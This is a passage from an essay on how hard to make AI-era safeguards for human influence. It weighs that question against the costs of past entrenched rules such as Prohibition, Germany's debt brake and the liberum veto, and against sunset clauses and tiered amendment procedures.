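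Existing institutions have also coped with serious threats in the past few years. South Korea's parliament and courts stopped Yoon, and Hungarian voters removed a government that had spent 16 years protecting itself. These cases are good evidence that a leader's attempt to entrench himself can fail, but weaker evidence about AI, because nobody could yet replace the soldiers, voters and judges involved.

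Oil states provide a partial test. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that countries with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and reported in 2011 that growing resource income did not generally make them more authoritarian. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that oil harmed democracy only after the 1970s, when governments took control of it from foreign companies. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. Its experience gives some support to building institutions before the money arrives, although the Norwegian state still needed its citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army.

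AI could also help a safeguard's defenders. Someone who lost a benefit could use it to understand the decision and write an appeal, and a union could use it to search thousands of decisions for a pattern of errors. Governments and large companies will usually have better systems and more data, so it is hard to predict who would gain more. A right to inspect that data would reduce their advantage.

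Other critics question the starting claim by Kulveit and colleagues that today's economies, states and cultures are "fairly aligned" with what people want. A 2014 study by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page gives reason to doubt it. They compared American public opinion with the outcome of 1,779 policy questions from 1981 to 2002, and found that average citizens' views had almost no separate effect after allowing for the views of richer people and organised interests. Later researchers found this too pessimistic. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reported in 2017 that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about 90% of the same questions, and that the rich got their way in 53% of the disagreements.

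Kulveit and colleagues say they aren't claiming that institutions satisfy people completely, and their argument requires only that people have some influence to lose. But a safeguard that froze people's present influence would also freeze the inequalities in it. Some people also can't easily use the rights they already have. In the United States, the share of adults in the lowest literacy group rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023, according to the government's education statistics agency. A right to contest an automated decision does little for someone who can't understand the letter announcing the decision, unless the law also provides a person to help.

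## What has it cost to undo entrenched rules that proved mistaken?

Entrenchment protects bad rules as well as good ones, so an AI safeguard that proves mistaken could be hard to correct. Five older entrenched rules give some idea of what correction involves. Many people came to regret each of them, although all five still have defenders.

### Prohibition

The Eighteenth Amendment to the US Constitution banned making, selling and transporting alcoholic drinks from January 1920. Repeal required approval from two thirds of both houses of Congress and 36 of the 48 states, so 13 states could block it indefinitely. In 1930 Senator Morris Sheppard, one of the amendment's sponsors, compared the chance of repeal to a hummingbird's chance of reaching Mars with the Washington Monument tied to its tail.

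By then the ban was visibly failing. The economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated in 1991 that drinking fell to about 30% of its earlier level, then rose to 60 or 70% within several years. New York had repealed its own enforcement law in 1923. The federal government made manufacturers add poison to industrial alcohol to stop people from drinking it, but bootleggers sold it anyway and many drinkers died.

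The Depression strengthened the case for repeal, because legal alcohol would create jobs and raise tax revenue. Democrats promised repeal and won the November 1932 election. Congress proposed the repeal amendment on February 20, 1933, and it took effect on December 5, after almost 14 years of Prohibition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-First Amendment and the End of Prohibition, Part 3*.

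Congress sped up the repeal of Prohibition by sending the Twenty-first Amendment to special state conventions rather than to state legislatures. In many legislatures, rural districts had more than their share of seats, and rural voters were more likely to support Prohibition. Voters elected the convention delegates, most of whom had already promised to support repeal, so the process worked much like a series of referendums. EBSCO's *Twenty-first Amendment* says nearly 21 million people voted in 37 states, 73% of them for repeal. A history of repeal in the online Drug Library says a committee of lawyers had already drafted the bills that states needed to set up their conventions. More than forty legislatures happened to be in session and could take up those bills.

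In March 1933 Congress passed an ordinary law that treated weak beer as non-intoxicating, which made it legal in much of the country eight months before the conventions repealed the amendment.

Davis (2008), in *Liquor Laws and Constitutional Conventions*, calls Prohibition an "ill-fated experiment", which is the usual verdict. The 73% vote makes it hard to believe the claim in *State Dates*, a page on a website that defends Prohibition, that the ban was still popular and state legislators were afraid to vote on repeal. The ban's effect on health is a better argument for it. In 2021 David Jacks, Krishna Pendakur and Hitoshi Shigeoka estimated that repeal led to more than 13,000 additional infant deaths between 1934 and 1939. There is no agreed total for the costs of Prohibition, and any fair total would have to subtract the deaths it prevented.

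### Germany's debt brake

In 2009 Germany wrote a limit on government borrowing into its constitution, the Basic Law. The federal government could normally run a deficit of no more than 0.35% of GDP, after adjusting for the economic cycle, and the states could run none. Changing the limit requires a two-thirds vote in both chambers of parliament.

Criticism of the debt brake had spread well beyond the left by 2019, when a research institute close to employers joined one close to unions in calling for more public investment. In 2024 the same two institutes estimated that Germany needed about €600 billion in additional public investment over ten years. The debt brake only partly explains that shortfall, because slow planning and understaffed local councils also held back investment. Germany's public debt fell from about 80% of GDP in 2010 to about 60% in 2019, helped by growth and low interest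 rates.

Governments found ways around the limit. They used its emergency exception during the pandemic, and in 2022 they amended the Basic Law to create a separate €100 billion fund for the army. They also moved €60 billion of unused pandemic borrowing into a climate fund, but the Constitutional Court struck this down in November 2023. The coalition never agreed on how to manage without the money and collapsed a year later.

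Friedrich Merz's Christian Democrats won the election of February 2025 after campaigning to keep the debt brake. Within weeks Merz proposed loosening it to pay for defence, as doubts grew about American support for Europe. He had to act before the new Bundestag convened, because the far-right AfD and the Left Party would hold 216 of its 630 seats, according to Eunews (2025), leaving the other parties six votes short of two thirds. The AfD opposed the change because it wanted to keep the brake, and the Left because it objected to military spending.

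Merz therefore used the old parliament, which could sit until March 25. Members of four opposition parties asked the Constitutional Court to stop the special session (Oppenhoff, *Bundestag adopts historic fiscal package*, 2025), but it went ahead. The Bundestag passed the amendment by 512 votes to 206 on March 18, and the upper house approved it three days later with 53 of its 69 votes, according to the Warsaw think tank OSW (2025). The amendment exempted most defence spending, let the states borrow a little, and allowed a €500 billion fund for infrastructure and climate projects.

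Merz needed the votes of the Greens, who refused until he promised €100 billion of the fund to climate policy. A supermajority requirement can therefore force concessions as well as delay a correction, although supporters of the climate spending would count this concession as a benefit.

The general limit remains in place and still has serious defenders. DW (2025) reports that Christian Lindner, then leader of the Free Democrats, argued that the change would burden future generations. Those generations can't vote, which is one of the better reasons for entrenching a borrowing limit.

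### The Delaney Clause

In 1958 Congress banned any food additive shown to cause cancer in people or animals. The ban, known as the Delaney Clause, applied however small the risk was. Congress could have repealed it at any time by ordinary law, but the clause's main rule on pesticides lasted 38 years.

The clause became stricter without any change in its wording, because chemists learned to detect much smaller traces. In 1977 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed banning saccharin, an artificial sweetener, after tests found tumours in rats. Dieters and diabetics protested, so Congress suspended the ban and required a warning label. Scientists later concluded that saccharin caused the tumours by a process that doesn't occur in people.

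The clause also made pesticide rules inconsistent. Regulators could weigh a pesticide's risks against its benefits on raw food, but the clause applied to processed food if processing concentrated the residue, so a trace that was legal on a tomato could be illegal in ketchup. The National Research Council concluded in a 1987 report that applying the same negligible-risk standard to raw and processed food would reduce cancer more than a strict ban on residues in processed food alone.

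The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to apply such a standard without new legislation. In 1988 it kept allowing four pesticides that it had found could cause cancer, reasoning that the risk was trivial, according to *Les v. Reilly*, Lohmeyer's summary of the resulting lawsuit. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the clause had to be read literally. The EPA then faced having to ban many pesticide uses that it considered safe.

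Four years later, both houses of Congress unanimously passed a new law, according to PFFC's *Food Quality Protection Act limits Delaney Clause*. It replaced the ban on pesticide residues with a standard that EPA's *Highlights of the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996* describes as "a reasonable certainty of no harm", and applied the same standard to raw and processed food. It also added protections for children, which gave environmental groups something in return.

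Nobody has a reliable total for what the clause cost. *The Nation's New Pesticide Law*, by the environmental campaign group EWG, says it affected perhaps 80 of 8,000 food uses of pesticides, so the direct cost may have been modest. Correcting it may also have cost money, since an article in the magazine *Resources* predicted that the new rules would raise food prices.

The clause still applies to other additives, as the Congressional Research Service's *Pesticide Legislation* points out. In January 2025 the FDA used the clause to ban the dye Red No. 3 from food, after consumer groups petitioned for it. The agency said the dye caused cancer in male rats through a process that doesn't occur in people. The clause's defenders value a flat ban because companies can't bargain over how much cancer is acceptable.

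### The Energy Charter Treaty

Italy can't repeal its remaining obligations under the Energy Charter Treaty, which lets foreign energy investors claim compensation from governments that treat them unfairly. Italy left in January 2016, reportedly to save on membership fees, but the treaty protects existing investments for 20 years after a country leaves, so investors who were already there can bring claims until 2036.

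The British company Rockhopper wanted to produce oil at Ombrina Mare, off Italy's Adriatic coast. After years of local protests, Italy's parliament banned new production near the coast, and the government refused the company permission in early 2016. Rockhopper brought its claim under the Energy Charter Treaty in 2017, after Italy had left the treaty.

In August 2022 arbitrators ruled that Italy had unlawfully expropriated Rockhopper's investment and ordered it to pay €190 million plus interest, according to Climate Case Chart, a database of climate lawsuits. Rockhopper said in a statement published by KeyFacts Energy that the interest was 4 percentage points above a standard bank rate, compounding from January 2016. Counting only the 4%, nine years of interest would have brought the total to about €270 million.

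In June 2025 a review committee unanimously annulled the award because the original tribunal had not been properly constituted, as *Insights from the Annulment for Improper Constitution of the Arbitral Tribunal* explains. Italy no longer owed the money, but the annulment didn't settle whether it had broken the treaty. Rockhopper had bought insurance against annulment and would receive €31 million, according to IISD's *Rockhopper Launches New ICSID Arbitration After Award Annulment* (2026). Rockhopper has now brought a new claim over the same ban, so Italy could still have to pay ten years after the government refused permission.

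Several EU governments decided in 2022 to leave the Energy Charter Treaty, mainly because it protected fossil fuel investments, and the EU left in June 2025. The EU and most of its members have also declared that investors from one member can't use the treaty to sue another. This declaration may shorten the treaty's effects within the EU, but it doesn't cover claims by companies based in Britain.

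Investors have a reasonable case for the 20-year rule. An offshore platform or wind farm takes decades to pay for itself. Without the rule, a government could encourage construction, then leave the treaty and change the terms. Renewable energy investors have also used the treaty, bringing dozens of claims after Spain cut its solar subsidies.

### The liberum veto

The Sejm, the parliament of Poland-Lithuania, made decisions by unanimous agreement. From the mid-17th century a single deputy could use the liberum veto, or "free veto", to end a session and cancel everything it had passed. Zielińska, in *Jak liberum veto „wygórowało” w Rzeczypospolitej*, traces the veto to an older custom of seeking agreement, combined with nobles' fear that kings would bribe the majority. Nobody had designed it as a constitutional rule, but the Sejm respected one deputy's veto in 1652, and later deputies treated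 this as a precedent.

Her figures show how the problem grew.

| King | Reign | Sessions | Sessions broken up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigismund III | 1587–1632 | 37 | 6 |
| Władysław IV | 1632–1648 | 15 | 3 |
| John Casimir | 1648–1668 | 20 | 7 |
| Michael | 1669–1673 | 6 | 4 |
| John III | 1674–1696 | 12 | 6 |

Under Augustus III, who reigned from 1733 to 1763, only one session of Poland-Lithuania's parliament passed any laws. Great landowners could get a deputy who depended on them to veto a session that might help the king or a rival family. Russia and Prussia also wanted the country weak and bribed deputies to use the veto.

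Rye prices give a rough estimate of the damage to the wider economy. After accounting for war, weather and wages, trading rye between Polish cities cost about a third less in the year after a Sejm completed a session of average length. Successful sessions set common taxes and measures, which made trade easier. There is no comparable estimate for the other four rules.

In the 1740s, Polish leaders planned to abolish the veto, which they could do by turning the Sejm into a confederation, a special assembly that decided by majority vote. Zielińska writes that Russia and Prussia threatened war. In 1761–63, the priest and reformer Stanisław Konarski published a four-volume argument for majority voting. The Sejm introduced majority voting for some economic matters in the 1760s, but in 1768 Russia made it adopt laws that preserved the veto for the most important decisions.

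A confederated Sejm finally abolished the veto on May 3, 1791, while Russia was fighting Turkey. Supporters held the vote early, while many opponents were away, a procedure Polish History calls "tantamount to a coup d'état". Russia invaded a year later, and by 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided the whole country. *Constitution and Reform in Eighteenth-Century Poland*, a 1991 Harvard lecture, argues that they destroyed Poland because the new constitution had made it governable.

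The veto was not the only cause of this. Local assemblies took many decisions that the Sejm couldn't, and *Liberum veto*, on the Lithuanian history website ldkistorija.lt, says that abolishing the veto earlier probably would not have saved the state. Malinowski's *Incredible commitment* (2025) attributes the deadlock to a small group of very powerful families and a king too weak to settle their disputes. If so, the veto was partly a symptom of that imbalance of power.

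Defenders of Poland's unanimity rule include the American politician John C. Calhoun, who wanted the slave states to be able to block national decisions. Bet On It's *Calhoun's Defense of Poland's Unanimity Rule* quotes him on how far the Poles had taken the principle, and adds that their system lasted about as long as the United States has so far. Roháč (2008), in *The unanimity rule and religious fractionalisation in the Polish-Lithuanian Republic*, argues that the veto's main effect was to secure religious freedom and domestic peace while religious wars were being fought elsewhere in Europe.

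### What caused the delay?

The dates for serious criticism in the table are approximate, because people rarely agree on when a rule has failed.

| Rule | In force | Serious criticism by | Time from then to change | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | 1920–1933 | About 1930 | 3 to 4 years | Poisonings, crime and lost taxes; no agreed total |
| Debt brake | From 2009, loosened in 2025 | About 2019 | 5 to 6 years | Some missed investment; no agreed total |
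| Delaney Clause, for pesticides | 1958–1996 | 1987 | 9 years | No agreed total |
| Energy Charter Treaty, for Italy | From 1998; protection ends in 2036 | 2022 | 13 years or more | €190 million award, annulled; new claim pending |
| Liberum veto | 1652–1791 | 1740s | Almost 50 years | Cost of trading rye about a third lower after a completed session, a saving lost when a veto ended one |

The voting threshold doesn't explain well how long these rules lasted. Prohibition had one of the hardest repeal procedures, but it ended within ten months of Congress proposing the change. The Delaney Clause could be changed by ordinary legislation, yet it lasted much longer. One likely reason is that millions of people noticed Prohibition every week, while few voters knew about pesticide limits and no politician wanted to be seen weakening a protection against cancer.

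A high threshold can still cause delay before any vote. During the 1920s many opponents of Prohibition asked only for legal beer and wine because they thought full repeal was impossible. In Germany the threshold nearly blocked the change. If Merz had waited another week, he would have needed votes from the AfD or the Left, and his party refused to cooperate with either.

Groups that profited from the rule had the most influence in Poland-Lithuania, where landowners benefited from the veto and controlled the deputies who used it. Bootleggers profited from Prohibition but could hardly lobby for it in public. The debt brake had few organised beneficiaries, although taxpayers who feared higher debts supported it. Energy investors had more influence than bootleggers or taxpayers because they could bring claims without persuading any politician.

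Outside obligations caused the longest delays in these cases. Italian voters faced Rockhopper's claim whichever government they elected, while Polish reformers faced an army. These pressures were very different, but in both cases the people living under the rule couldn't remove it by agreeing among themselves. The EU's conditions, which helped restore independent courts in Poland, work partly for the same reason, so outside obligations can make a mistake as hard to undo as a good reform.

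### Did evasion reduce the harm?

Evading entrenched rules sometimes helped. The EPA's tolerance for tiny risks probably did little damage and kept useful pesticides available. Confederated parliaments let Poles pass laws when the ordinary procedure had become useless. Legalizing beer in 1933 was a sensible way to relax Prohibition, which was about to end anyway.

Evading the rules could also cause new harm. Drinkers couldn't tell whether illegal alcohol was safe, and sellers bribed police officers. In Poland-Lithuania, local assemblies took over work that the Sejm left undone, but great landowners dominated many of them. Spain has refused to pay most of the awards that solar investors won under the Energy Charter Treaty, so interest and legal costs have kept growing.

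A workaround can also delay reform by making the rule bearable. In both the Delaney and debt brake cases, reform followed a court ruling that closed the workaround. Congress changed the pesticide rules four years after the court rejected the EPA's policy, and Germany loosened its brake 16 months after the court rejected the climate fund transfer. The link is weaker in the German case, because fear of Russia and doubts about the United States were more immediate reasons for the change.

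The same could happen to a rule requiring human review of benefit decisions. If reviews took too long, managers might tell staff to approve the software's recommendations without reading the files. Claimants would get their money sooner but lose the protection, and lawmakers might conclude from the short processing times that the rule was working.

### The mistakes people remember

These five cases can't show how often entrenched rules turn out to be mistaken, because they are famous partly because the rules went wrong. When a rule prevents harm, there is usually no event to record. Nobody can name the people who avoided cancer because of the Delaney Clause, or describe the religious war that Poland-Lithuania might have had without its veto.

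Suppose a country has 100 entrenched rules, and 80 of them do more good than harm while the other 20 do the reverse. If half the bad rules cause a scandal but only one good rule in twenty prevents something that people notice, the public will remember ten failures and four successes, so entrenchment will seem to fail 71% of the time instead of 20%.

The evidence is also biased in the other direction, because the best-known mistakes are often ones that people eventually undid. This makes correction look easier than it is. A bad rule that nobody has managed to remove might still have enough supporters to keep historians from calling it a mistake.

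Of the 27 amendments to the United States Constitution, only the Eighteenth, which established Prohibition, has been repealed. This suggests that Prohibition was an unusual case, although some of the other 26 may also be bad and survive because the Constitution is hard to amend.

Comparing places with different rules can also reveal the harm a rule prevented. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve thalidomide without better evidence that it was safe. Doctors in West Germany and many other countries were already prescribing it, and about 10,000 children were born with severe defects. The United States had fewer than 20 known cases. If every country had refused the drug, Kelsey's decision might have looked like needless delay.

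The harm done by safeguards for human influence will often be easier to see than the good. A family that waits four months for a benefit because reviewers are overworked can tell a journalist what happened. But when a reviewer corrects the software's mistake, the family may never learn of it unless the agency records every decision its reviewers overturn.

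## How should durability be weighed against the chance of being wrong?

Legislators have to decide how hard to make a safeguard's repeal before they know whether the safeguard works. A short formula shows what that decision depends on:

V = pB/(r + d) − (1 − p)C/(w + d)

- V is the rule's expected value, compared with having no rule.
- p is the chance that the rule is right, meaning that it does more good than harm.
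- B is its yearly net benefit if it is right, and C its yearly net harm if it is wrong.
- r is the repeal hazard if the rule is right, and w the repeal hazard if it is wrong.
- d is the discount rate, which is how much less a benefit counts for each year people have to wait for it.

A rule with a 10% chance of repeal each year lasts ten years on average, so without discounting it is worth ten times its yearly benefit. Discounting at 3% a year reduces that to 1/(0.10 + 0.03), or about 7.7 times.

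This example uses invented numbers. Let B and C both be 1 and d be 0.03. An ordinary statute has a repeal hazard of 10% if it is right and 20% if it is wrong, because people notice some mistakes and press for repeal. Entrenchment cuts these hazards to 2% and 4%. The statute is then worth 7.7p − 4.3(1 − p) and the entrenched rule is worth 20p − 14.3(1 − p), so entrenchment is better if p is above about 0.45.

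| Assumptions about the entrenched rule | Better than a statute if p exceeds | Better than no rule if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| C = 1, w = 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| C = 3, w = 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| C = 1, w = 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| C = 3, w = 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.54 |

An entrenched rule has to pass both tests. In the third row, legislators who think the rule has a 25% chance of being right should prefer entrenching it to passing it as a statute, but doing neither would be better still.

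The most useful property is selective durability, meaning that a rule is hard to repeal when it is right and fairly easy to repeal when it is wrong. Tripling the harm of a mistake raises the first threshold from 0.45 to 0.71, and making mistakes easier to correct brings it back to 0.45. The statute's exact hazards matter less, since the first threshold would be 0.47 if they were 5% and 10%, which is closer to the record of young American federal programmes.

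The formula doesn't account for a rule that is right when it passes but becomes wrong later, which is an important possibility for AI. Suppose everyone is certain that a safeguard is right today, but each year it has a 5% chance of becoming harmful, perhaps because automated decisions have become much better than human ones. With C = 1, the statute is worth 4.3 and the entrenched rule only 2.9, even though p is 1. If legislators can correct the entrenched rule at a rate of 10% a year once it goes wrong, its value rises to 6.2 and again exceeds the statute's.

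The hazard r should also include the chance of evasion, because officials who ignore a good rule destroy its benefit as surely as a repeal would.

### When is it worth waiting?

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed in 1974 that an irreversible decision should meet a higher standard if people will learn more later. Their work mostly concerned the environment. A developer can leave a valley alone this year and build on it next year, but can't easily do the reverse. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value".

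Suppose a permanent safeguard has a 60% chance of being right, and would bring a total benefit of 10 if right and a total harm of 10 if wrong. Adopting it now has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2. Waiting two years would reduce the possible benefit to 8 but reveal whether the safeguard is right, so legislators could adopt it only if it is. The expected value of waiting is 0.6 × 8, or 4.8.

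But this assumes that they will still be able to adopt the rule in two years. If the chance that opponents can block it by then is above 58%, it is better to act at once. This argument for early safeguards follows from Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment. Acting now and waiting can both be irreversible, since a bad safeguard may be hard to repeal and an automated agency may be hard to staff with people again.

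Waiting also helps only if somebody learns something in the meantime. New York's short-lived review rule never bound an agency, so it produced no evidence about whether human reviewers caught mistakes or merely delayed payments. A legislature could learn more from a weaker rule that took effect and required agencies to publish how often reviewers overturned the software's decisions. It could entrench the rule later if the results were good, although the rule's supporters might lose their majority before then.

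### What does a higher voting threshold cost?

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave the standard account in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They asked what voting rule a person would choose before knowing which side of future disputes she would be on. A larger required majority makes it harder for others to impose decisions that harm her, but it also means agreement takes more time and bargaining. The best rule minimises the combined burden of harmful decisions and bargaining, and it may differ from one subject to another. She might want a high threshold for taking away her home and a low one for setting the speed limit.

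Bargaining becomes especially difficult close to unanimity, because each remaining holdout can demand more for a vote. Germany's Greens used similar leverage on a smaller scale when they traded their votes on the debt brake for climate spending.

Critics such as Brian Barry and Douglas Rae objected that blocking a decision can harm people too, since a minority can keep a bad rule in place just as a majority can impose one. Rae showed in 1969 that a simple majority is best for a person who expects to favour change as often as she opposes it and who cares equally about both. Supporters of a higher threshold therefore need a reason to think that wrongly changing a rule is worse than wrongly keeping it. The reason is clear for a rule against cancelling elections, because voters may never get a chance to reverse a mistaken repeal. It is much less clear for a rule on who first reads a benefit application.

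Low thresholds also have drawbacks. Balkinization (2022), a constitutional law blog, notes that very easy amendment can make politicians less willing to negotiate constitutional compromises. They would have little reason to give anything up for a promise that the next majority could cancel.

### May one generation bind the next?

In the 1789 *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, Jefferson argued that no society can make a perpetual constitution, or even a perpetual law, because "the earth belongs always to the living generation". Using a French mortality table, he calculated that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead within 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this to 19 years and said that every law naturally expired then, and that enforcing it any longer was "an act of force and not of right".

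Jefferson also rejected the reply that later generations can simply repeal what they dislike. That would be enough, he thought, only if a majority could always get its way fairly. In practice, he wrote, representation is unequal, factions capture public councils and bribery corrupts them, so a law that expires is easier to control than one that needs repealing. His objection applies even to ordinary statutes, and more strongly to entrenched ones.

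Madison replied that the dead can leave improvements as well as burdens. The Federalist Society's *The Earth Belongs to the Living*, a short video on the exchange, summarises his view that people who benefit from improvements such as the Constitution owe something in return. Madison also worried that if every law expired on a known date, few people would invest as the date approached, and the country might briefly have no government.

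The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron made a different objection in *Law and Disagreement* (1999). He argued that people disagree in good faith about which rights matter and what they require, and that majority voting treats them as equals, whereas an entrenched right gives extra weight to whoever won the argument first. He also rejected the popular comparison between entrenching a right and Ulysses having his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them. Ulysses knew that his judgement would fail, but a later majority that wants to change a rule may have thought about it and reached another conclusion.

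Jon Elster made the Ulysses comparison famous in 1979 but later doubted it. He concluded that people who write constitutions are often trying to bind others rather than themselves. Some of the original argument still holds, because a majority may know that it tends to act badly in a panic, for example after a terrorist attack, and may want to slow itself down.

Stephen Holmes replied that some rules make democratic choice possible, as the rules of chess make it possible to play. A majority that abolished elections would take power away from every later majority, so preventing it from doing so protects future generations. This argument doesn't depend on anyone's judgement failing.

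In his 2024 article *Democratic Revisability and the Legitimacy of Constitutional Entrenchments*, Hohnerlein accepts this for free elections, free speech and equal chances for opposition parties. But he points out that detailed electoral rules work well as rules of the game even if a simple majority can change them. Some defended the special majority for Chile's election law by arguing that it stopped a governing coalition from rewriting the rules in its own favour. Hohnerlein sides with critics who answered that general standards of fairness, enforced by courts, protect better against this.

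He also rejects the idea that broad initial agreement can justify entrenching any rule, whatever its content. Agreement can fade, and the possibility of binding later majorities tempts parties to use the constitution for ordinary policy. He cites Austria, where coalitions of the two largest parties passed many amendments to serve their own interests. They gave constitutional status to limits on taxi licences after the Constitutional Court had struck those limits down.

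Under Hohnerlein's approach, the case for entrenchment is strongest for the democratic process and for rights that express respect for individuals, and weaker for cultural traditions and economic policy. A right to know that software refused your claim, and to challenge the refusal, would fit the first group fairly well. New York's ban on replacing state workers with AI looks more like economic policy.

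Kulveit and colleagues suggest that protecting jobs may also protect democracy, if governments listen to people partly because they need their work. That could be true, but the same argument could justify entrenching almost any economic policy that kept people employed. Anyone who relies on it should have to show that a particular kind of work gives people influence, as soldiers' work plainly does, and that ordinary law can't protect that work.

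### How well do sunset clauses work?

A sunset clause raises the repeal hazard of good rules as well as bad ones, so it is useful only if legislators are much more likely to renew the good ones. Suppose a rule expires every ten years unless renewed, and legislators have a 90% chance of renewing it if it is right and a 30% chance if it is wrong. Its average yearly hazard is then about 1% if it is right and 12% if it is wrong, which is very good selective durability. If deadlock lowers the chances of renewal to 50% and 20%, the hazards rise to about 7% and 16%, close to those of the ordinary statute in the first example.

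American experience includes both good and bad results.

| Law | Original term | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Federal approval of local voting changes, 1965 | Five years | Congress renewed it four times; the Supreme Court disabled it in 2013 |
| Independent counsel law, 1978 | Five years | Congress renewed it three times, with a lapse, then let it expire in 1999 |
| Ban on certain semi-automatic weapons, 1994 | Ten years | Expired in 2004 |
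| Sixteen surveillance powers in the Patriot Act, 2001 | About four years | Congress made fourteen permanent in 2006 |

The Voting Rights Act of 1965 is the most encouraging precedent for a safeguard for human influence. It required places with a history of racial discrimination, mostly in the South, to get federal approval before changing their voting rules. Each renewal gave supporters an occasion to organise and collect evidence, and in 2006 Congress extended the requirement for another 25 years by 390 votes to 33 in the House and 98 to 0 in the Senate. But the renewals did not make legislators update the formula for choosing the places covered, which still used data from the 1960s and 1970s. In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013) the Supreme Court struck the formula down as outdated, and Congress has not agreed on a new one.

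The independent counsel law let a court-appointed lawyer investigate senior officials. Republicans disliked how it was used against the Reagan administration, and Democrats disliked how it was used against President Bill Clinton, so both parties were content to let it expire. If the law did encourage endless investigations, its sunset clause corrected a mistake without the need for a repeal vote. But officials who might be investigated also had a reason to want the law gone.

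The weapons ban shows how letting a law expire unless it is renewed can help its opponents. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to attach a ten-year renewal of the ban to a bill protecting gun manufacturers from lawsuits. The bill's supporters then voted against it, the bill failed, and the ban expired that September. The larger health insurance subsidies expired in a similar way in 2025.

The Patriot Act had the opposite problem. Its sunset clause reassured legislators who had doubts about granting new powers in a hurry, but by the time they voted again, officials were using the powers and could argue that losing them would be dangerous. A temporary permission to automate could become permanent in the same way, especially if the agency had already dismissed its caseworkers.

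Sunset reviews of whole agencies have worked less well than their supporters hoped. Thirty-six American states adopted them between 1976 and 1981, but the political scientist Richard Kearney found in 1990 that a dozen had since repealed or suspended them. The reviews took a lot of time and gave politicians leverage on unrelated issues. In 2017 the lieutenant governor of Texas, Dan Patrick, held back a bill to keep the state's medical licensing board in existence because he wanted a special session on other subjects, including restrictions on transgender people's use of public toilets. He got the session, and legislators saved the board, but the bill on toilets failed.

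A review clause is gentler, since the rule stays in force while somebody reports on it, but it is also easier to ignore. The European Commission must review the EU's data protection regulation every four years. Its 2020 and 2024 reports did not propose rewriting Article 22, but the Commission proposed doing so in November 2025.

Another possibility is to let the entrenchment expire while the rule itself stays in force. A right to a human decision might need a two-thirds vote to change for its first ten years and a simple majority after that. Richard Albert has suggested a related approach for constitutions, in which a provision is impossible to change for a period and merely difficult to change afterwards. The US Constitution temporarily entrenched the slave trade by stopping Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808 and making that protection unamendable until then.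 Congress passed a ban that took effect on January 1, 1808, the first day it could. The expiry date made the correction easy, but for almost twenty years no majority could lawfully have ended the protection.

### Harder rules for a smaller core

Legislators can also make some parts of a constitution harder to amend than others. In *Tiered Constitutional Design*, Dixon and Landau (2018) recommend an easy procedure for most provisions and a demanding one for what they call the "democratic minimum core", which includes free elections, independent courts, limits on executive power and the freedoms that opposition parties need. South Africa uses a version of this design. Two thirds of the National Assembly can make most amendments, but changing the constitution's founding values takes three quarters of the Assembly and the support of six provinces.

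*Justification by constitution and tiered constitutional design* (2024) justifies drawing the line there on the grounds that there is far less scope for reasonable disagreement about the minimum core than about ordinary constitutional rules. This partly answers Waldron, although people can still disagree about what belongs in the core.

Somebody also has to decide which procedure a change requires, and opponents of a safeguard will argue for the easier one. Ecuador's constitution clearly separates its amendment procedures and requires the Constitutional Court to choose between them. When President Rafael Correa wanted to abolish presidential term limits, the court let Congress, which he controlled, do it alone, despite strong arguments that the change altered the constitution's fundamental structure and needed a referendum. Colombia has no clear system of this kind, yet its court stopped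 Álvaro Uribe from seeking a third term. Dixon and Landau attribute much of the difference to Correa's control over the judges.

The text still helped Correa's opponents outside court. They argued that such a basic change should go to a public vote, and after large protests Congress delayed the change until after the 2017 election. Correa's successor held a referendum in February 2018, and voters restored the term limits. Paraguay's constitution explicitly required a constituent assembly to change the length of a president's time in office. The Senate used the easier procedure anyway in 2017, but protests, along with pressure from the Catholic Church and the United States, persuaded the lower house to reject the change.

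Referendums are useful in a higher tier because voters sometimes reject a popular president's request for more power, as Venezuelans did in 2007 and Bolivians in 2016. But Hugo Chávez won a referendum in 2009 that dealt only with term limits, and Bolivia's constitutional court let Evo Morales run again despite the 2016 result. Dixon and Landau also suggest making voters or legislators decide one subject at a time, so that a president can't hide an unpopular change among popular ones.

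They warn that putting too much in the higher tier would make the whole constitution rigid again. Hungary's Fidesz did roughly this with its cardinal laws. Opponents of AI regulation could do the same by describing a company's freedom to automate as a fundamental economic right.

The most extreme tier, the unamendable clause, can itself be dangerous. When President Manuel Zelaya of Honduras proposed a poll on replacing the constitution in 2009, his opponents suspected that he wanted to escape its unamendable term limit, and the dispute ended in a military coup. Dixon and Landau think the clause may have added to the frustration, because it left the two sides with no procedure for change that both could accept.

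### Two votes with an election in between

Many attempts to remove a safeguard depend on a temporary majority. Requiring a second vote after an election gives voters a chance to replace the legislators before the change takes effect. Norway also requires a two-thirds majority, but Sweden lets simple majorities amend its constitution if they vote the same way before and after an election. Unlike a permanent minority veto, this delay can stop a temporary majority while still letting a lasting one correct a mistake.

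Delay gives little protection against a party that keeps winning. It can also preserve the work of a government that voters have just rejected. If Hungary had required a second vote after an election, Fidesz would normally have had to wait until 2014 to finish adopting its constitution, but it won two thirds of the seats again that year. Under the same rule, Tisza would have had to keep Fidesz's appointees until 2030, unless it called an early election.

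Opponents can use the waiting period as well. A first vote to protect human decisions would give agencies notice, and they could automate before the second vote. After a first vote to remove the protection, managers might stop enforcing it. A temporary freeze on dismissing reviewers or signing long software contracts would limit this. The legislature might also need a way to suspend a harmful rule for a few months in an emergency, although a government could abuse that power by declaring emergencies too readily.

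### Procedures instead of detailed policies

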